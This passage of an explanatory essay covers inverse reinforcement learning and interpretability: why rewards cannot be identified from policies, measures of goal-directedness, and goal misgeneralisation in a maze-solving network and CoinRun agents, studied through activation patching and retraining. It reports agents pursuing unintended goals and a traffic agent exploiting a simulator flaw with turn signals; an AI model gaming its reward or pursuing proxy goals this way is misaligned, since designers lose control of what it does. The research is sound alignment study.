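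More recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, which most policy surfaces have, and finds that the reward can also vary freely wherever the policy never goes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data don't resolve the ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the probabilities depend only on differences between the scores in a state, so raising them all by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

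*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit such a policy. One of them is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. If the toy controller's force were normally distributed around its formula's value, this logarithm would be −(u + 0.5x + v)², apart from a scale and a constant. That is the last cost in the table above with its sign reversed. To narrow down the many possible rewards, the method selects for those that are zero almost everywhere or have some other simple structure. This is reasonable if the designer's reward was simple, but we can't determine from the policy whether it was.

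### The traffic car

Wu and colleagues rewarded the traffic-smoothing car for the average speed of all 22 cars, with a penalty on acceleration. Nothing on the car's heat map indicates this reward, and the network receives only two of the 22 speeds. The heat map instead suggests that the car aims to match the leader's speed at a headway of about 12 m.

A better method of inference would still have trouble, because a selfish reward would have almost the same best policy. Cars can't overtake on a single-lane ring. Let Φ be the average distance from the learned car forward to each of the 22 cars, counting itself as zero. Then

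average speed of all cars = the car's own speed + rate of change of Φ

Φ always lies between zero and the length of the ring, so its changes never add up to more than one lap, however long the car drives. Replacing everyone's speed with the car's own speed in the reward is therefore potential shaping. The match would be exact without discounting, but with Wu and colleagues' discount of 0.999 per step, the two rewards differ by a further 0.01Φ. When the learned car's spacing grows from 11.4 to 14.8 m on the 250 m track, Φ increases by about 1.7 m, which changes the reward by only 0.017 m/s.

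So even if we knew the network was optimal, we couldn't tell whether its designers rewarded it for helping everyone or only itself. Training on the selfish reward could still produce a different network, since shaping affects how easily an agent learns. The best policies for the two rewards would also differ on a highway with several lanes, where a car can gain speed by weaving past the others.

The network probably isn't exactly optimal for either reward, because it has so few inputs and weights. Inferring a reward then requires an assumption about how, and by how much, the policy falls short of the best one.

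### When the agent may make mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what we can infer without any such assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a planner, a procedure that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and errors. A planner p and a reward R explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

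Any reward will do, because the planner may be one that ignores the reward and always returns π. The toy controller has at least these explanations:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the formula | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | −(u + 0.5x + v)² |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | (u + 0.5x + v)² |
| Maximises the total reward | −(0.25x² + u²) |
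| Minimises the total reward | 0.25x² + u² |

In the last row, the agent's goal is to keep the mass far from the target, but it always chooses the worst action for that goal. It therefore pushes with the same force as the sensible agent in the row above.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simplicity does not rule out that explanation, though most people would reject it as contrived. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length.

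The first three explanations are also close to the simplest possible. Any planner and reward that explain the policy also produce it, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of these three explanations adds only a few instructions to the policy. An explanation of human behaviour that people would accept is probably much longer. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

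The last step is a conjecture about people, and it doesn't apply to the toy controller, because "Minimise the total of 0.25x² + u²" is about as short as the formula for the force. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but no ordinary language would favour the sensible agent much over its mirror image. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", such as a view of what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else was trying to do.

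Some assumptions about rationality can be tested. For example, a linear controller with k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.5 also brings the mass to rest, but solving for the weights gives q₂/r = 0.5² − 2 × 0.5 = −0.75, which rewards speed. We can therefore reject the hypothesis that this controller is optimal for a cost with positive or zero weights on x², v² and u². *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) uses a general version of this check for linear controllers.

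But the result depends on which cost functions the researcher allows. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, in discrete time, any linear controller that brings a linear system to rest is optimal for some quadratic cost, if that cost can include products such as xu. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that only one set of weights on the state fits when the cost has a restricted form and covers a limited number of steps. Whether the answer is unique may therefore depend more on the allowed form of cost than on the controller.

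A slightly wrong model of the agent doesn't always ruin the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to find a perfect model of human behaviour, so they work out how much error each standard model can tolerate.

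### Watching the agent in other environments

Observing an agent in several environments narrows down its reward, if we assume the agent acts optimally. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely can identify a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and an added constant. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

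Changing the discount γ can also help, because it appears in the shaping formula. Under certain conditions, the best policies for two different discounts determine the reward up to a constant. In an example from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), with 10 states, 5 actions and a single discount of 0.95, a reward inferred from the exact policy closely reproduced that policy but clearly differed from the true reward.

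Friction has a similar effect in the toy example. Suppose that the track now slows the mass with a force equal to its speed. The term v·u then no longer cancels over a run, and an agent that minimises its cost on the new track reveals which cost it has. The distance gain k₁ stays at 0.5 in all four cases, but the speed gain k₂ changes:

| Track | k₂ for 0.25x² + u² | k₂ for 0.25x² + u² + vu |
|---|---|---|
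| No friction | 1 | 1 |
| With friction | 0.41 | 0.73 |

This only works if the agent finds the best policy again on the new track. The toy controller is a fixed function, so its speed gain would remain at 1. An observer who assumed it was optimal there would infer a cost of 0.25x² + 2v² + u², with a heavy penalty on speed that nobody intended. The same applies to a trained network once its weights are fixed. Running it on other roads shows how well it drives there but not what it would have learned. Retraining it on each road with the same reward would show that, but anyone able to do so already has the reward in the training program.

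Inferring a reward function in one environment and using it in another is risky for a related reason. Suppose an action leads to state A or B with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 in both states, and another gives 10 in A and −10 in B. Both average zero, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to A, the first function gives it 0 and the second gives it 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred reward can take any average value wherever the environment has changed, if the reward is allowed to depend on the next state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more hopeful result, that data from sufficiently different environments guarantee that an inferred reward function will work in a new one, even if other functions also fit the data.

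For many purposes the exact reward doesn't matter. As Skalse and colleagues point out, someone who wants a good policy for the same environment can use any reward that has the same best policy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to two-player games, looking for a reward that leads to approximately the same best response. Predicting what a memoryless policy will do requires only its surface and a simulation of the environment, not a reward.

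### Does a small controller have a goal?

The reward used in training is separate from the goal of the finished policy. Anyone with access to the training program can look up the reward, but the traffic network doesn't receive it as an input, and nothing in the car needs to calculate it after training. A policy may also pursue something other than what its reward was meant to encourage, as the maze-solving network did. Whether a policy has a goal of its own depends on what we mean by a goal.

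One approach attributes a goal to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies this by how well a policy's actions fit the hypothesis that it is optimising a given function. If nobody knows the function, the method covers every function of some chosen variables. The toy controller perfectly fits the hypothesis "minimise the total of 0.25x² + u²", so on this approach it has a goal as much as any other system does.

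*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) sets a stricter standard. A goal-directed policy should adapt to new circumstances, and it probably has to choose its actions by their consequences. By that standard the toy controller has no goal. It multiplies its two inputs by fixed gains and adds the results without predicting anything, and it keeps the same gains when friction makes them wrong for its supposed cost function. The traffic network is a less clear case, because it also smoothed traffic on tracks shorter and longer than those it trained on. But a fixed reaction to the car ahead could do that too, and the network's 28 numbers leave little room for a model of what 21 other drivers will do next.

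Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a fact about goals to discover. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. Even if the mouse finds cheese, it may have wanted that particular piece, any cheese, or just food.

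The traffic car raises the same problem. "Match the leader", "match the leader at 12 m" and "keep moving without hard braking" all describe parts of its heat map reasonably well. A test with a leader at another speed could rule out some of these, but a more detailed description could always replace them. Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism is stronger if we want to know which description is the car's real goal than if we only want a convenient description of what it does. Several descriptions can be useful at once, but for a fixed function of three inputs they may differ only in wording.

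## What the surface leaves out about mechanism and training

Two networks can have exactly the same response surface and compute it in different ways. A common building block of neural networks is the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here are two small networks with one input:

Two units: relu(x) − relu(−x)

One unit: relu(x + 10) − 10

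Both networks output x for every x between −2 and 2, so their plots over that range show the same straight line. The difference between them appears when we set the output of the first unit in each network to zero.

| Network | x = 1 | x = −1 | x = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 1 | −1 | −12 |
| One unit | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Two units, first one off | 0 | −1 | −12 |
| One unit, switched off | −10 | −10 | −10 |

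At x = 1, the output drops to 0 in one network and to −10 in the other. The intact networks also differ below x = −10, where the one-unit network stays at −10.

A wider plot would reveal that last difference here, but widening the plot doesn't always work. Suppose we build the toy controller from each network by feeding in −0.5x − v and limiting the network's output to between −1 and 1. The limit turns everything below −1 into −1, so the two versions produce the same force at every position and speed. An engineer would still want to know which version is in the machine, because if the first unit failed, the two-unit version could no longer push right, while the one-unit version would always push left at full strength.

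### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The maze-solving mouse network shows how much harder this problem is in a large network. It comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), where the mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse often ignored it and went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds this task, traces the idea to Evan Hubinger.

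Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. A mouse that got stuck in unfamiliar mazes would instead show a loss of capability.

To make the distinction precise, the researchers compare two explanations of a recorded path, a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal and a mixture of arbitrary policies. If the first makes the path more probable but the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, one agent kept going to the place where its goal used to be, and the first explanation made its path millions of times more probable than the second. The second explanation was better for an agent that had only memorised a route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also requires a list of possible goals with a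 probability for each, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity about rewards.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks in detail. The network has 3.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and no memory, and its input is an image of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner.

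Each arrow plot shows the policy for only one arrangement of walls and cheese. In these plots, the mouse tends to go to the cheese when it is close and otherwise heads towards the top right, though in some mazes it stops short of the corner. A blog post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), with the same title as the paper, describes a maze where the mouse was three squares from the cheese and still left for the top right. The researchers had expected two goals, the cheese and the corner, and at first treated everything else as an exception. They later decided this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals are richer.

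### Predicting the choice from outside

Each arrow plot covers only one maze, so the researchers also collected statistics. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A logistic regression on three distances was 82.4% accurate on held-out mazes. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

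| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| From the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line | 75.9% |
| From the decision square to the cheese, in steps | 81.9% |
| From the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Turner and colleagues give an example of a mouse that detours four squares for cheese near the corner but, in another maze, won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

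The straight-line distance to the cheese is more surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls and an efficient agent would count only steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving out this distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They also tested 13 networks, including this one, with training regions of different sizes. The effect was in the expected direction in nine, absent in three and reversed in one, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

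Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because the mouse samples its actions from the network's probabilities. Even perfect predictions wouldn't reveal the mechanism. The network might compute where the cheese is and combine that with a tendency to head for the corner, or it might respond to many local patterns in the image without representing the cheese's position.

### Changing the network from inside

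The network processes the image in layers. Each convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each number in a grid is an activation. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, 32,768 in total. The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels that had high values at the cheese's location.

A channel could track the cheese without influencing the mouse, so researchers tested for influence by changing the activations. For each of 200 mazes, they ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels into a run on the first, and let the network finish its calculation. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This is good evidence that the channels influence the choice,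 mainly through the position of the cheese. They must also carry some other information, because the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

Another measurement gave weaker results. The table shows the average change in the action probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
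| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As Mini and colleagues expected, only the cheese channels have a larger effect when the cheese is somewhere else. But most of the channels' effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. The researchers point out that they may have picked channels with a strong influence in general, and that the average doesn't distinguish many small changes from a few decisive ones. The second point is plausible because most of a maze is corridor, where the mouse has only one sensible way to go.

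The researchers also redirected the mouse by setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. This worked best for targets near the path to the top-right corner.

To measure how well the edits worked, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path from the start to each target square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would have about a 3% chance of walking ten steps without a pause or a wrong turn, though it could still reach the target later. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The network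 probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

In a further experiment, the researchers recorded how all 32,768 activations change when cheese appears in a maze while the mouse is at the start, then subtracted this change at every step of a run. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In some mazes, but not all, it behaved just as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the change instead had no effect. With a similar set of numbers for the top-right corner, adding it attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Nobody has fully explained these differences.

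It is also unclear how to describe the cheese channels. A reader of the blog post asked why it describes channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied that "motivation" is only shorthand for a part of the calculation that draws the agent to a target. Both descriptions fit the experiments, because in either case moving the high value moves the mouse. Finding a part of the network that changes how far the mouse will go for cheese, but not where it looks for it, would help distinguish them. Without that, even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the agent's goal is.

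### A channel for "go up"

Mini and colleagues didn't work out how the later layers use the cheese channels. A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, started with the last convolutional layer instead. It compared two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and to the right in the other. Channel 121 had a much higher total activation when the way was up. The table shows what happened at decision squares where this total was above 30, with 1,000 mazes in each row.

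| Position of the cheese | Way to the cheese is up | Mouse goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Outside it | 39.1% | 95.1% |

In mazes like those used in training, the cheese is almost always up when the total is high. In other mazes, a high total usually indicates that the corner is up, but the final layers still send the mouse up. That would explain how a skilled agent can end up in the wrong place, since the final layers work as before and only their input has become unreliable.

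The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them instead of 40%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. The result is weaker evidence that the channel is responsible for goal misgeneralisation, because the mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so weakening any upward push would probably help. The follow-up also does not establish why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner. The author guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then to the cheese, and that training ended before the old habit had disappeared.

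### Retraining with one thing changed

A guess about training is hard to check on a finished network. The network's weights, like its surface, result from everything that happened in training, and neither shows which part of training had which effect. The most direct test is to train the agent again with one thing changed.

Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues found that networks trained with the smallest regions, 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 squares, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares at all. Restricting the cheese to a small region during training was therefore a cause of the mouse's preference for the corner.

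A second experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right, which it still did in tests where the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. Few people would have guessed from the original agent's behaviour that such a small change would help so much.

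CoinRun also shows that one training process can produce two substitutes for the intended goal. The training method learns a policy along with an estimate of future reward. In levels where the agent could pass through the wall at the end, the estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through the wall in all 114 cases. A plot of the estimate would suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, whereas a plot of its actions suggests moving right.

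Many agents are trained in several stages, and an early stage can have lasting effects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents in one or two stages. Each stage rewarded the agent for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. They tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects and counted how often it reached each one first. The preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features from the first stage often continued to attract an agent after the second, even if the second stage didn't reward them.

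Their explanation is a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Each training stage raises the value of its goal to a fixed level. In the simplest version, colour and shape share the increase equally. If the level is 1 and all values start at 0, training on a red cross gives 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "cross". A red ring is then worth 0.5, so a second stage with only red rings adds just 0.25 to "red" and 0.25 to "ring".

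| Order of training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent in the first row would prefer a black cross to a black ring, even though it trained on rings most recently. Both agents assign a value of 1 to their latest goal, so they could behave alike whenever that goal is the only object in the maze.

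Brown and Young's full model also allows some features to gain value faster than others. They extended the data to 298 agents, some of which had seen a second, unrewarded object in training. The model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87%, so the order matters much less overall than what the stages contain. The researchers trained each agent only once, so an individual agent's preferences could partly be due to chance.

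Shape usually guided these agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach yellow lines and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns to follow evidently depends on the particular colours and shapes, and perhaps on details of the network, so assuming a general rule is risky.

### The traffic car without its penalty

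The traffic-smoothing car's reward includes an acceleration penalty, but a car can learn to drive smoothly without one. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car on the same kind of ring without the penalty. One version rewarded the average speed of all 22 cars, and the other rewarded only the learned car's own speed. Both versions settled to a constant speed and reduced the stop-and-go waves at every track length the researchers tested.

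Smooth driving evidently doesn't require the penalty. But we can't conclude that the penalty had no effect on the earlier network, because Yan and colleagues also used a much larger network, trained it without an estimate of future reward, and chose a fixed set of track lengths instead of random ones. Because training is partly random, a proper test would require training the 28-number network several times with the penalty and several times without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the heat maps. With five runs of each, if the penalty had no effect, the probability that all five networks trained with it would brake more gently in a given situation than all five trained without it would be 1 in 252.

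The two rewards without the penalty can be compared more cleanly, because the method was otherwise nearly the same. On a single-lane ring, both led to the same kind of driving, as one would expect from the earlier argument about potential shaping.

On a two-lane ring, where cars in one lane can pass those in the other, the selfish car removed the waves only in its own lane. The car with the shared reward reduced them in both lanes by flashing its turn signal, which made simulated drivers in the other lane slow down. This exploits a flaw in the simulator, though Yan and colleagues note that human drivers might also slow down for a signal. The selfish car also flashed its signal often, and the researchers don't know why its pattern was ineffective. A plot of acceleration alone would leave out the signal.

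Yan and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that imitates the result on the single-lane ring:

- Below the target speed, accelerate at 75% of the maximum.
- Above the target speed, brake at 75% of the maximum.
- At the target speed, do neither.

The rule has one adjustable number, the target speed, which they tuned separately for each track length. It achieved slightly higher average speeds than the learned policies. Like Controller A in the comparison of heat maps, it ignores the leader, so it depends on the simulator's safety checks to avoid hitting a slower car. The learned network can't work this way, because it doesn't receive the track length as an input and has to determine a suitable speed from the car's own speed and the leader's speed and distance. Similar average speeds are therefore weak evidence that two policies have similar surfaces, let alone similar mechanisms.

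### How much is left to find in a small network?

The maze network may make the problem look worse than it is. The ring-road network has only six hidden units, each a function of the same three inputs as the whole network, so we can draw each unit as a heat map over the same axes. The first three units are tilted planes that flatten out at both ends, much like the surface of the toy controller. The other three combine their outputs, and the last four numbers turn the result into an acceleration. The six extra heat maps and the network's 28 numbers show every step of the calculation.

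Different numbers don't always mean a different mechanism, either. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every number that leads into or out of a unit doesn't change the network's output. Neither does reordering the units within a layer, as long as each keeps its connections. Each layer therefore has 2³ × 3! = 48 arrangements, and the network has 48 × 48 = 2,304, all of which do the same calculation with the labels changed.

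For a network this small, the objection is mostly right, and there may be little mechanism left to find once we have both the surface and the weights. The maze network has 125,000 times as many weights, so listing them explains almost nothing. But even for the small network, we can't tell from the weights whether the acceleration penalty made a difference. The table shows what kind of evidence to look for under each meaning of "why did it do that?"

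| Meaning of "why" | Evidence that can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: which steps led from the input to the action? | Changing parts of the network and measuring the effect, or reading the weights if there are few | Swapping the 11 cheese channels between mazes |
| Training: what made the policy respond this way? | Retraining several times with one thing changed | Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels |
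| Goal: what is the action for? | The training program, for the reward; tests in new situations plus assumptions about mistakes, for an aim of the agent's own | Moving the cheese away from the corner |
| Environment: how did the agent get into this situation? | Recorded runs, or a simulation of the policy and its environment together | Adding a delay of 1.1 seconds to the toy controller |
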